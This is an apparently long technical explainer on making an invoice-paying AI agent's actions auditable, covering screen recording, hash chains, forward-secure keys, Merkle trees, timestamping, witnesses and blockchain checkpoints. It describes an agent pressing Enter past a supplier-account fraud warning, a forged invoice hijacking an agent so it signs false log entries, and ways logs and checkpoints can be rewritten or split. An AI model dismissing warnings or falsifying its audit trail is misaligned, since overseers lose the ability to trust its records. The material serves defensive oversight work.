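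Suppose that in step 5 of the invoice run the model outputs two actions in one turn. The first is to click "Submit", and the second is to press Enter, because the portal usually displays a confirmation prompt. This time the portal displays a different message.

| Time | What happens | One screenshot per turn | One frame every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:10.0 | The completed form is on screen | Captured | Captured |
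| 10:14:11.0 | The agent clicks "Submit" | – | – |
| 10:14:11.4 | A warning appears: the account number is new for this supplier | – | – |
| 10:14:12.2 | The agent presses Enter and the warning closes | – | – |
| 10:14:14.0 | The payment reference appears | Captured | – |
| 10:14:15.0 | The payment reference is still on screen | – | Captured |

Neither set of stills includes the warning. The finance manager had approved the payment, but a new account number can be a sign of invoice fraud, and the firm would want to know that the agent had clicked past the warning. A video at ten frames per second would show the warning in about eight frames.

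If an event occurs at a random time and is shorter than the interval between stills, the chance that a still catches it is its duration divided by that interval. Longer events are always caught. This warning lasts 0.8 seconds, so stills taken every five seconds have a 0.8 ÷ 5 = 16% chance of catching it. The five-second interval is realistic, since *StreamEmbed* (2026), a paper on searching old screenshots, uses it for a history of an agent's screen that people could consult to verify the agent's work.

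Agents themselves miss changes that happen between screenshots. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) cites several studies in which single screenshots missed intermediate states of a changing screen. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to name the first command in a terminal recording. The agent missed the command at first, kept waiting, and found the answer on its sixth step through lucky timing. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

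Zhang and colleagues record continuously instead. Their harness starts the video before the agent's first decision, stops it after the run, and uses the time of each action to cut the recording into one clip per step. This is better for a payment agent because the clips can show loading screens, pop-ups and animations that come and go between stills.

Even continuous video doesn't show what the model saw. In the example, the video would prove that the warning was on screen, but the model had already chosen to press Enter and received no image of the warning. It would be wrong to conclude that the model read the warning and ignored it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) separates three facts: the application served a page, the harness delivered an image of it to the model, and the model understood it. An auditor can check the first two from records, but cannot infer the third from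 either.

Their experiments show how much the way an agent receives information can matter. In one set of tasks, a clinic changed an appointment's location after the agent had first seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the final page had no information about the location, in 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder to check it, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location.

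A harness should keep the exact images it sent to the model as well as the video. In MyPCBench, the screen measures 1280 × 800 pixels, but the Claude agent resizes each screenshot to 1280 × 720. The model's context (the material it can see at one time) holds only the 20 most recent screenshots, with a text placeholder for each older one. A harness that saved only the final context of a 60-turn run would lose most of the images.

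### Choosing which frames to review

A complete recording is of little use if the reviewer skips the frame that matters. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to select good runs as training data. The judge assessing the agent's process received at most ten evenly spaced screenshots, and the judge assessing the outcome received screenshots from at most the last five steps. In a run with 50 screenshots, the process judge would receive one in five. That may be enough for selecting training data, but an auditor who sampled screenshots this way could easily miss a single bad payment.

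*EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for whether an agent's answers rest on what it saw, notes that a judge given all the screenshots at once must work with shrunken images and loses detail, while one given a few at a time loses the context. The researchers instead had a model turn each screenshot into structured text and gave the judge the text. The judge's verdicts then agreed with human judgments more closely than when it used the raw images, but it could not consider anything the first model had failed to extract.

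For the payment claim, an auditor can better choose which video to watch by using the log. The auditor can watch the video around every submission the log records, including rejected ones, and then a random sample of the rest in case the log omits something.

### How much storage a recording needs

Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles 400 invoices a month. Each run lasts six minutes and takes 20 turns, which is close to the pace and length of the human tasks in Wang and colleagues' dataset. The screen measures 1280 × 800 pixels, each still is 0.5 MB, and the video runs at ten frames per second and averages 500 kilobits per second. The still and video sizes are assumptions that the firm should check on its own screens.

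Shah and Kathrotia (2026) measured an average of 524 bytes per text log record in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The table assumes one record per turn.

| Record | Per run | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text log, 20 entries | 10 KB | 4 MB | 50 MB |
| One screenshot per turn, 20 images | 10 MB | 4 GB | 48 GB |
| One screenshot every 5 seconds, 72 images | 36 MB | 14.4 GB | 173 GB |
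| Continuous video | 22.5 MB | 9 GB | 108 GB |

Video of one run comes to 22.5 MB (360 seconds × 500,000 bits per second ÷ 8), compared with about 11 GB uncompressed. Compression helps so much because a desktop barely changes from moment to moment. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* puts ordinary background activity, such as a blinking cursor, at under 0.05% of pixels per second, or roughly 500 pixels on this screen. A video file mostly stores changes, while each still stores the whole screen again, so under these assumptions the video takes less space than a still every five seconds.

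A 4K screen has about eight times as many pixels, so the video would take about 73 GB a month if file size grew in proportion. That is still manageable for one agent, so storage is a weak reason for this firm to prefer stills. A company with a thousand such agents would have more reason to save space, and could keep full video only for runs that involve payments.

A firm that runs its own harness can save every image that passes through it, but one that rents a hosted browser or desktop depends on what the provider records. Before relying on a hosted service, the firm should check whether the provider keeps video or only stills, how long it keeps them, who can delete them, and whether the firm can export the original files. A replay on the provider's website is less useful if an auditor can't obtain the file behind it.

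### Making a recording tamper-evident

It is better to hash a recording in short segments than as one finished video, because a single hash would show the auditor that the video had changed but not where. The recorder hashes each segment as soon as it is complete and writes the hash to the log with the segment's number and its start and end times. With ten-second segments, a six-minute run needs 36 hashes, which take up 1,152 bytes in total with SHA-256. If someone later edits the seconds around the warning, only the segment containing them will fail the check, and a gap in the numbers will reveal a deleted segment. Shorter segments also leave less time to alter the video before the recorder hashes it.

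The log entries also need links to individual images. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the entry for an observation includes the screenshot's hash, and the entry for the next action records the clicked position or element and points back to that observation. An auditor can then check that an image is the one the harness linked to the click. The harness must keep the exact file it hashed, because a frame extracted from compressed video will generally differ slightly from the original screenshot, so its hash won't match.

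Some screenshot hashes in logs are unsuitable for this. Zhang and colleagues use shortened hashes to recognise repeated screens, and state that these are not a security measure. As with the invoice and its stored hash, a firm could replace both the video and the log, so the hashes in the log need their own protection, such as a hash chain.

Two standards add signatures to media files. Under the media signing specification from ONVIF, an industry body for network cameras, a camera hashes its video frames and signs the hashes as it records. Someone with the video can check which camera's key signed it and whether anyone has altered the signed frames. The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) attaches a signed manifest to an image or video. The manifest can name the tool that produced the file and list later edits, and it contains hashes that tie it to the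 content. People can remove a manifest, so a file without one is not necessarily a forgery.

Signatures don't prove that a recording's content is true. A camera would sign footage of a fake payment portal just as it would the real one. Signatures also can't show that the agent did nothing before the recording started or on another screen.

Another weakness of desktop recordings is that the recorder is usually software on a computer the operator controls, whereas a camera can keep its private key in hardware that makes the key hard to extract. The manufacturer could stage a run, record it and sign the result.

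### Redaction and the sealed original

A recording of the invoice run would contain bank details, emails and perhaps the names of people who have nothing to do with the payment. Shah and Kathrotia note that a hash can replace an identifier in a text log, but not an image that someone needs to look at. They suggest storing only part of the screen, storing only the changes between frames, or removing personal data before archiving.

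Software can help find sensitive material, but it makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues let contributors inspect their recordings before uploading them, then used human reviewers and an AI model to look for private information. The model sometimes gave a recording the highest sensitivity rating because a password field was visible, even though nobody had typed in it. Software could also miss a real password if the recording includes a keyboard log. A portal usually displays a password as dots, so the video looks harmless, but the log may contain the password in full.

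Any redaction changes the file and therefore its hash. An auditor who receives a video with the account numbers blacked out can't match it to the hash in the log, and can't tell from the hash alone whether the firm covered an account number or a warning. A sealed original solves most of this problem:

1. The recorder hashes the original segment and logs the hash before anyone edits the video.
2. The firm encrypts the original and gives the decryption key to someone outside the team that runs the agent.
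3. An editor makes a redacted copy. The log records its hash, the original's hash, the editor's name, the areas covered and the reason.
4. The auditor works from the copy. If they doubt it, the key holder opens the original, and the auditor checks its hash and compares the two versions.

The firm should hash the original recording before redacting it, because a hash computed afterward cannot be used to check what the editor removed. The key holder should also be independent enough to open the original even when the firm would prefer not to.

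Keeping the original is risky, because a thief who obtained both the file and the key would have everything the firm tried to hide. No auditor needs passwords to test the payment claim, so the recorder should leave them out from the start and log that it did so. An auditor may need account numbers to check where the €8,400 went, so the firm should keep those in the sealed original for as long as someone might audit the payment.

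## Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The chain also protects any hashes of invoices and video that the log contains. Software needs a fixed rule for turning an entry into bytes before it can build a chain.

### Turning an entry into bytes

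Many agent logs store entries as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. These two lines contain the same information about invoice 4471:

`{"payee": "Toolmaker", "amount": 8400.00}`

`{"amount":8400,"payee":"Toolmaker"}`

A program that reads either line gets the same payee and amount. But a hash function works on bytes, and the lines differ in order, spacing and number format, so their hashes are unrelated. If the harness hashed the first line and a database later returned the second, an auditor would find a mismatch even though nobody had altered the payment record.

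Canonical serialisation avoids this by giving each entry exactly one written form. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules for JSON. Software following them removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names at every level and writes numbers in one standard way. Both lines above then become the second line. Lists keep their order because it can carry meaning.

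The firm still has to be careful with long numbers and names. JCS treats every number as a double-precision value, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. The payment references 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same number, so someone could swap one for the other without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text. JCS also leaves characters unchanged. A computer can encode the "ü" in a supplier's name in two ways that look identical on screen but produce different hashes, so every program that handles the log must preserve the original encoding.

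The Agent Flight Recorder instead uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with its own fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. Either format works if the firm and the auditor use the same one, so Sharif allows only JCS in the Agent Audit Trail.

### The chain rule

In Sharif's format, every entry after the first contains a field computed from the previous entry:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(entry N − 1))

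The hash covers the whole previous entry, including that entry's own prev_hash field. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry in the chain.

The table shows a chain of three entries for steps 3 to 5 of the invoice run. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. The auditor computes the last column, which isn't part of the log.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Computed hash of this entry |
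|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent submits €8,400; portal rejects it | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Finance manager approves €8,400 | 3f9a | c71e |
| 3 | Agent submits €8,400; portal accepts it | c71e | 5d20 |

Suppose an employee wants the payment to look unauthorised, and changes the approved amount in entry 2 to €840. The auditor checks the chain from the beginning:

1. Entry 1 has the hash 3f9a, which matches the value stored in entry 2.
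2. The edited entry 2 has the hash 08b4, but entry 3 contains c71e, so verification fails.

The auditor now knows that either entry 2 or the hash stored in entry 3 has changed. The failed check doesn't show who made the change or what the original amount was, so the auditor would look up the approval in the bank's register. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1 but still contain c71e.

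The entries in a hash chain must follow a single order. If two tools finish at the same moment and the harness links both results to the same earlier entry, the chain splits in two. The Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all entries through one writer, while Sharif requires a separate chain for each parallel path.

### Rewriting the chain

After changing entry 2, the employee could hide the edit by replacing c71e in entry 3 with 08b4. This changes entry 3's own hash from 5d20 to e93c, but no later entry contains the old hash, so every check passes.

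In a longer log, the employee would also have to recompute every later entry, which software can do quickly. At 400 invoices a month and 20 entries per invoice, the manufacturer's agent produces 8,000 entries a month. The Flight Recorder's prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record and chain an entry, so at that speed the employee could rebuild a month's log in about 0.4 seconds. They wouldn't need a password or key, because anyone can compute SHA-256. A plain hash chain can therefore expose accidents and careless edits, but not edits by a competent forger who can write to the whole file.

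The last entry is vulnerable even to a careless edit, because no later entry contains its hash. The employee could change the amount in entry 3, or delete the entry, and the chain would still be valid. This is a serious weakness for a payment agent, because the last entry may be the payment.

Sharif's format recommends closing each session with an entry that gives the number of entries and a combined hash. If the closing entry is missing, someone may have cut off the end of the log, or a crash may have interrupted it. Someone who can rewrite the file can also write a new closing entry, so the auditor needs an earlier checkpoint that the forger could not alter to detect a full rewrite. The next section describes outside witnesses, which provide such checkpoints.

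### Signatures with a key the agent does not hold

If the entries are also signed, the employee can still recompute the hashes of entries 2 and 3 but can't sign the new versions without the private key, so it matters where the firm keeps that key. Sharif's format signs entries with the agent's own key. If an attacker uses a forged invoice to hijack the agent, and the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the key, the attacker may be able to sign false entries.

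*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent's runtime holds no keys. A service on another machine decides whether to allow each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. A hijacked agent can still request a bad payment, but it can't rewrite the service's record of the request.

The separate machine offers less protection against the firm, which may control both machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an auditor must still trust the operator if the append-only log is kept inside the operator's systems. The *aiAuthZ* design has the same limit, because only an outside copy of the latest hash can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole table.

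Signatures don't prevent truncation either. If the employee deletes entry 3, the signature on entry 2 remains valid.

Signing takes much longer than hashing. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a logger that handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core and spent 83% of its processing time on signatures. They estimate it could handle about 17,000 events a second by signing the state of the log once every 16 events. This is safe because each signed state also covers all the earlier events. The manufacturer's agent produces about one entry every 18 seconds, so its logger can easily sign every entry.

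### Keys that change after every entry

A fixed key also lets a thief who steals it in December forge October's entries. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* proposed replacing the key after every entry. Cryptographers call the resulting property forward security, or forward integrity.

Before logging starts, the logging machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry j, the logging machine then does the following:

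1. It encrypts the entry and computes a chain value: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted entry, entry type).
2. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). This code works like a signature, except that the same secret key both creates and checks it.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ. (The actual formula also includes a fixed label.)

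Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so a thief who finds A₄ can't work out A₃. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can derive every key and check every code.

Suppose an attacker takes over the manufacturer's logging machine just after it has written entry 3 and erased A₃. The attacker can't change the approved amount in entry 2, because a valid code for the new version would require A₂. They can delete entry 3 but can't write a valid replacement, and the trusted computer will detect the gap when it next receives the log. If the attacker takes over before the machine has erased A₃, they can write a valid replacement for entry 3.

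The attacker can write anything from entry 4 onwards. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey himself cautions that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

A firm that is dishonest from the start could keep a copy of A₀ and later rewrite the entire month. The scheme depends on the logging machine erasing its old keys, which an auditor can't confirm from the log. Even an honest firm may find erasing keys difficult. The open-source Python logging library waxseal offers evolving keys for agent logs, but its documentation warns that Python can't reliably wipe a key from memory.

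Anyone who holds A₀ can forge entries as well as check them. An auditor who holds it can check that the log is unchanged, but can't prove to anyone else that they didn't alter it themselves. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter raise this objection to shared-key schemes and consider them unsuitable for public financial audits. Public-key schemes avoid the problem but require more computation from both the logger and the verifier.

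### Merkle trees

To prove that an entry belongs to a chain like Sharif's, the firm has to supply every later entry up to a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter and keeps the other entries private. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Software first hashes each entry. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which is called the root. The five steps of the invoice run produce this tree:

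| Hash | Computed from |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | Steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one hash each |
| g | a and b |
| h | c and d |
| k | g and h |
| Root | k and e |

The fifth hash has no partner at the lower levels, so it joins at the top. The software also puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

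An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the auditor has the root and the firm discloses step 4, the finance manager's approval. The auditor hashes the entry to get d, and the firm supplies c, g and e. The auditor computes h from c and d, then k from g and h, and finally the root from k and e. If the result matches the auditor's root, the approval they read is the one in the log. An approval edited to €840 would produce a different root. The auditor learns nothing about the other steps except three hashes.

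A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with all the entries of a shorter one. Suppose the auditor kept the root for the first three steps and now receives the root for all five. The firm supplies the hashes c, d, g and e. The auditor can rebuild the old root from g and c, and the new root from all four hashes. If someone had changed step 3 in the meantime, the firm couldn't supply hashes that produced both roots.

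Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so an inclusion proof in a tree of n entries needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, each taking 32 bytes with SHA-256.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (one month for the manufacturer) | 13 | 416 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 agent actions, which matches the 14 hashes the formula predicts. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof.

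Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events by replaying four million real events from their department's servers 20 times. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a hash chain would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, while their tree needed about 3 KB. The 3 KB is more than the minimum in the table, partly because each node also held data for searching the log.

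The search data lets an auditor check that the firm hasn't left anything out of a search result. For example, each node could store the largest payment below it, and the hash above would cover that figure. If the auditor asks for every logged payment over €5,000, the firm can omit a branch only if the largest payment in it is €5,000 or less. The firm therefore can't hand over only the approved payments. The search would miss two payments of €4,200 towards the same invoice, though, so the firm would also have to store totals per invoice.

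A Merkle tree is no harder to rebuild than a hash chain. Zhang's system uses a tree to record agents on personal computers, and Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine could alter the stored entries and build a new tree. A dishonest firm could also keep two trees and show different ones to different auditors. The auditors would discover this only by comparing roots.

Somebody also has to request the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if whoever runs a log knows nobody will ever check a particular root, they can tamper with the events it covers. An auditor can check a random sample of roots, as long as the firm can't predict which ones.

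Some Merkle trees mishandle odd numbers of entries. *Full Disclosure* (Voight, 2012) revealed that Bitcoin's software duplicated an unpaired last hash, so the lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c had the same root. The Flight Recorder pads its trees in a similar way, so a payment log that lists the final payment once could have the same root as one that lists it twice. Because the Flight Recorder numbers its events, a verifier that checks the numbers should detect the duplicate, but one that checks only the root could miss it. The tree that Laurie and colleagues specify needs no padding.

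### The Flight Recorder tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much protection each of these layers adds. They compared five configurations, each of which adds one layer to the one before:

- **Baseline:** plain JSON
- **Schema:** structured fields in deterministic CBOR
- **Chain:** a SHA-256 hash chain
- **Merkle:** a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events
- **Full:** publication of a hash for each batch on a public blockchain

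The experiment tested four attacks on a synthetic log of 10,000 events: editing an event, deleting one, swapping the order of events, and forking the log, which means presenting a second version of its history. It tested each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the last two events.

| Configuration | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
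|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No configuration produced a false alarm. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, one of the ten positions tested. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on the choice of positions, and a chain should expose the same careless edit at 9,999 of the 10,000 positions.

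The Merkle layer closed this gap because the tree for the last batch already contained the final event's hash. This protection starts only when the recorder completes a batch. At 20 entries per invoice, the manufacturer's agent would need five invoices to fill a batch of 100, and until then the latest payment would be as vulnerable as in a plain chain. The firm should therefore close a batch at the end of every run.

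The edits in these tests left behind hashes that no longer matched, so the 100% figures don't show that the local layers would stop a competent forger. An attacker with full control of the machine could recompute the chain and the trees, and would then have to get past the published hashes or a copy of the log stored elsewhere. The researchers also ran the tamper tests only once, on a log they had generated themselves, and didn't compare their system with signed or timestamped logs. The tests are good evidence that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how often it would catch real attackers.

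The researchers measured overhead more thoroughly, in 30 runs with different synthetic logs. The table gives the results for logs of 10,000 events. The 99th percentile is the time within which the recorder finished 99% of events.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Schema | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
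| Chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The full system described by Bindschaedler and colleagues takes about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with about 20 for plain logging, an increase of roughly 27. They describe the entire 48 microseconds as added time. On the five real coding runs they replayed, the increase was about 14 microseconds.

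Every hundredth event takes much longer because the recorder has to build a Merkle tree and, in the full system, sign a blockchain transaction. Even a 30-millisecond delay is negligible for an agent that takes 18 seconds per turn, so performance is not a good reason for the manufacturer to omit these protections.

### Disclosing a single entry

The firm may want to show an auditor the approval for invoice 4471 without revealing every other supplier's bank details. The Flight Recorder allows this by separating each event's content, called the payload, from a short record of the event. The record holds the event's number, time and tool name, the hash of the payload and the hash of the previous record. The chain and the trees cover only these records, and the recorder encrypts the payloads and stores them elsewhere, so an auditor can check the whole chain without reading any payload.

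Each payload has its own encryption key. The recorder derives the keys in two stages, using a standard function called HKDF:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

If an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the firm hands over the keys for those three. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes it, compares the result with the hash in the record, and then checks the record's inclusion proof. The auditor can't use these keys to work out any others.

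This arrangement works only while the firm cooperates in good faith. A court or regulator that obtains a batch key can derive the key to every event in that batch, including events unrelated to the investigation. If the firm loses the only copy of a payload, the hash still shows that the payload existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

### Erasing a single entry

A firm may have to erase personal data from its log, but deleting an entry would break the chain. With the Flight Recorder, the firm can't make a payload permanently unreadable just by deleting the event key, because it can derive the same key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the firm must destroy the batch key material or encrypt it again under another key. According to their formula, the firm can also derive the batch key from the master secret, so destroying the batch key alone wouldn't be enough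 either.

To erase content, the system in *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted payload, keeps the rest of the row, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid because the row's hash covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted text. The firm would also have to delete any backups of the payload.

The remaining hash can still reveal the deleted content. If someone knew every detail of a payment except the amount, they could hash the payload with every possible amount up to €10,000, which takes only a million attempts, and look for a match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each payload before hashing it, and deleting that number together with the payload.

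Sharif's format handles erasure less well. It replaces the erased entry with a "tombstone", which has a different hash, so the link to the next entry breaks. The tombstone stores the original entry's hash so that the verifier will accept the break. A dishonest firm could use this to remove an inconvenient entry and claim that someone had made a privacy request. The chain wouldn't protect the reason or date stated in the tombstone, because the next entry contains the original entry's hash, not the tombstone's.

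Firms may also want to delete old entries to save space. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a firm prove that it deleted only entries of an agreed kind, such as entries that don't concern payments over €5,000. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the entries from one server, which removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. After a deletion, the firm can no longer produce proofs for log states within the deleted stretch, so auditors have to check those states beforehand.

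Any erasure can leave an auditor unable to reach a verdict. For example, if the firm has erased the content of the finance manager's approval, the log shows that an approval existed but not its amount. The auditor then cannot judge the payment unless the bank's register still has the details.

### False alarms

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log. waxseal's documentation describes a company that added fields to the data covered by its hashes without giving the new format its own version. The verification software then applied the new format to the old entries, and they all failed. In another incident, in August 2026, the developers of an agent-memory tool accidentally released a database change. When they went back to the previous version of the software, it would not open the newer database, and the only way around the error was to turn off the safety checks.

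To avoid such failures, waxseal hashes a small header with fixed fields, including the hash of the payload. Developers can then add fields to the payload without affecting how the chain works. Each header also contains a fingerprint of its own format. If the verification software doesn't recognise the fingerprint, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than "broken".

An auditor shouldn't treat "unverifiable" as harmless, because the order of checks in the documentation suggests that someone could edit an entry, give it an unknown fingerprint and get this milder result. The auditor should run the check again with software that supports the format, so the firm needs to keep old versions of its verification software for as long as it keeps the logs.

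Crashes and faulty storage can also break a chain. Sharif's draft acknowledges this, yet requires verifiers to flag any mismatch as tampering. It would be better for the software to report which link failed and let the auditor investigate the cause. The draft does require the harness to add an entry explaining the gap when it restarts after a crash, which gives the auditor somewhere to start.

Zhao proved that a valid chain can't rule out actions that the operator never recorded, so it is a mistake to treat a valid chain as complete. waxseal reports the state of the chain and, separately, the number of entries it failed to write, and it distinguishes a count of zero from "not measured".

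## Timestamps, outside witnesses and attested hardware

A checkpoint is a short commitment to a whole log at one moment, typically the number of entries and the latest hash. The manufacturer's harness could compute one every evening, but if the firm keeps all the checkpoints itself, it can replace them along with the log. If the firm learned in November that an auditor was coming, it could add a forged approval to the log for 14 October, when the agent paid €6,100 without one, and rebuild every hash from that day on. It could also keep two logs, each of which would pass every check on its own, and show one to its insurer and the other to the auditor. Tulpa's *Witness Service*, the documentation of a small project for recording exchanges between agents, calls this a split-view attack.

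Outside parties can partly close this gap. A timestamping service can confirm that a log existed at a given time, and a witness can confirm that the firm has shown everyone the same log. A suitable processor can also provide evidence of which software wrote the log.

### Proving when a log existed

The harness takes the time from its own computer, and the firm can set that clock to any date.

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at Bellcore, described a service that timestamps documents without reading them. A client sends the hash of a document, and the service returns a signed certificate with the hash and the time. To guard against a client bribing the service to backdate a certificate, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates together. Each one contains data from the previous client's request, and the service later tells each client who made the next request. To backdate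 a certificate, the service would have to insert it between two that other clients already hold. The two researchers later founded a company that published a summary hash in the *New York Times* every week, which made the sequence even harder to rewrite.

Most timestamping services today follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001 that doesn't require linking. The firm would use one as follows:

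1. The harness sends the service the hash of the evening's checkpoint, with a random number.
2. The service returns a signed token that contains the hash, the random number, a serial number and the time.
3. The auditor later hashes the checkpoint, compares the result with the token and checks the service's signature.

The timestamping service never sees the log. But unless its tokens are linked to one another, the auditor has to trust the service to be honest, keep accurate time and protect its signing key.

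A token shows only that the log existed by a certain time. If the service timestamps the checkpoint at 18:00 on 6 October, the entry for the finance manager's approval was written no later than that. The firm can also prove that an entry was written after a certain time by including a value that nobody could have predicted earlier, such as the hash of the latest block on a public blockchain. Neither method shows whether or when the manager approved the payment.

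A timestamping service also signs any hash it receives, so on 14 October the firm could prepare two versions of the day's log, one with an approval and one without, and get a valid token for each. In November it could show the auditor whichever version was more convenient.

### How a checkpoint exposes a second version

To prevent this, somebody outside the firm has to keep a record of which version came first. Suppose the firm sends its bank a checkpoint every evening. In November it inserts the forged approval, rebuilds the log and gives it to the auditor, who hashes the rebuilt log up to the length recorded in each checkpoint. The hashes in this example are invented.

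| Checkpoint | Entries | Hash held by the bank | Hash computed from the auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 3,260 | 7b1c | 7b1c |
| 14 October | 3,640 | e05a | 41f7 |
| 15 October | 4,000 | 26d8 | b390 |
| 30 October | 8,000 | c9d2 | 0a6e |

The first 3,260 entries are unchanged, and the first alteration is among the 380 entries of 14 October. The later hashes also differ, as expected in a hash chain. The bank has learned nothing about the firm's suppliers, since it holds only a few numbers and hashes.

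If the firm had kept two logs from the start, it could have sent the bank checkpoints from one and its insurer checkpoints from the other. The bank and the insurer would discover this only by comparing their checkpoints. If two checkpoints signed with the firm's key had different hashes for the same number of entries, the firm would have signed two histories. If the checkpoints covered different numbers of entries, the bank and the insurer would need a consistency proof from the log's Merkle tree.

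### Public logs and countersigning witnesses

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, relies on such comparisons. A log's operator regularly signs the current root of its tree, and website owners watch the log for certificates they didn't request. The operator could still show one victim a false tree. Zhang explains that outsiders defend against this by exchanging the signed roots they have seen, which is called gossip.

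Major browsers reject certificates that lack signed promises from logs, so a certificate authority gains little by skipping the logs. Agents face no equivalent check, because a payment goes through whether or not the harness recorded it. The bank could add one by having its portal refuse any payment from the agent's login without proof of a log entry.

Gossip depends on people remembering to compare. A more reliable arrangement is for witnesses to check each checkpoint before anyone uses it:

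1. The firm signs a new checkpoint and sends it to a witness, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness saw.
2. The witness checks the signature and the proof, which shows that the new log only adds to the old one.
3. The witness stores the new checkpoint and countersigns it.
4. The auditor accepts a checkpoint only if it has enough countersignatures.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. If a checkpoint needs countersignatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints need 2*k* countersignatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. A single dishonest witness could therefore be enough for a split view when two of three witnesses must sign, while the firm would need three dishonest witnesses when four of five must sign. Requiring four of five also makes outages more likely, because the firm couldn't complete a checkpoint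 while two witnesses were offline.

A firm that doesn't want to recruit witnesses for its own log can register its checkpoints in someone else's. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for this, called SCITT. The IETF published it as a standard in June. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can check the registration without contacting the issuer.

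The manufacturer could register each evening's checkpoint as a statement, but it could still register two conflicting checkpoints for the same day. Both would be in the log, but an auditor would have to look up everything the firm had registered to find them. An auditor who checked only the receipt supplied by the firm would miss the second checkpoint.

Developers have begun to apply these ideas to agents. *Verifiable ACRs*, an IETF Internet-Draft from February 2026, uses concepts from SCITT and hardware attestation in a proposed format for records of agent conversations.

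### Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain

The Agent Flight Recorder publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain, through a program of about 30 lines called a smart contract. For each batch of events, the contract stores a 32-byte hash, the hash of the previous checkpoint, the batch number, the sender's address and the time of the block. Each checkpoint is computed from the batch's Merkle root and the previous checkpoint:

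checkpoint(t) = H(Merkle root of batch t, checkpoint(t − 1))

If the firm later removes a whole batch, the next checkpoint won't match. But if the recorder leaves an event out of a batch before publishing it, the contract can't reveal the omission.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain spares the disputing parties from agreeing on a trusted intermediary in advance. That is true of the place where the firm publishes its checkpoints, but the auditor must still know which contract and sender address belong to the firm. A firm with two addresses could publish two complete histories and give each auditor a different address.

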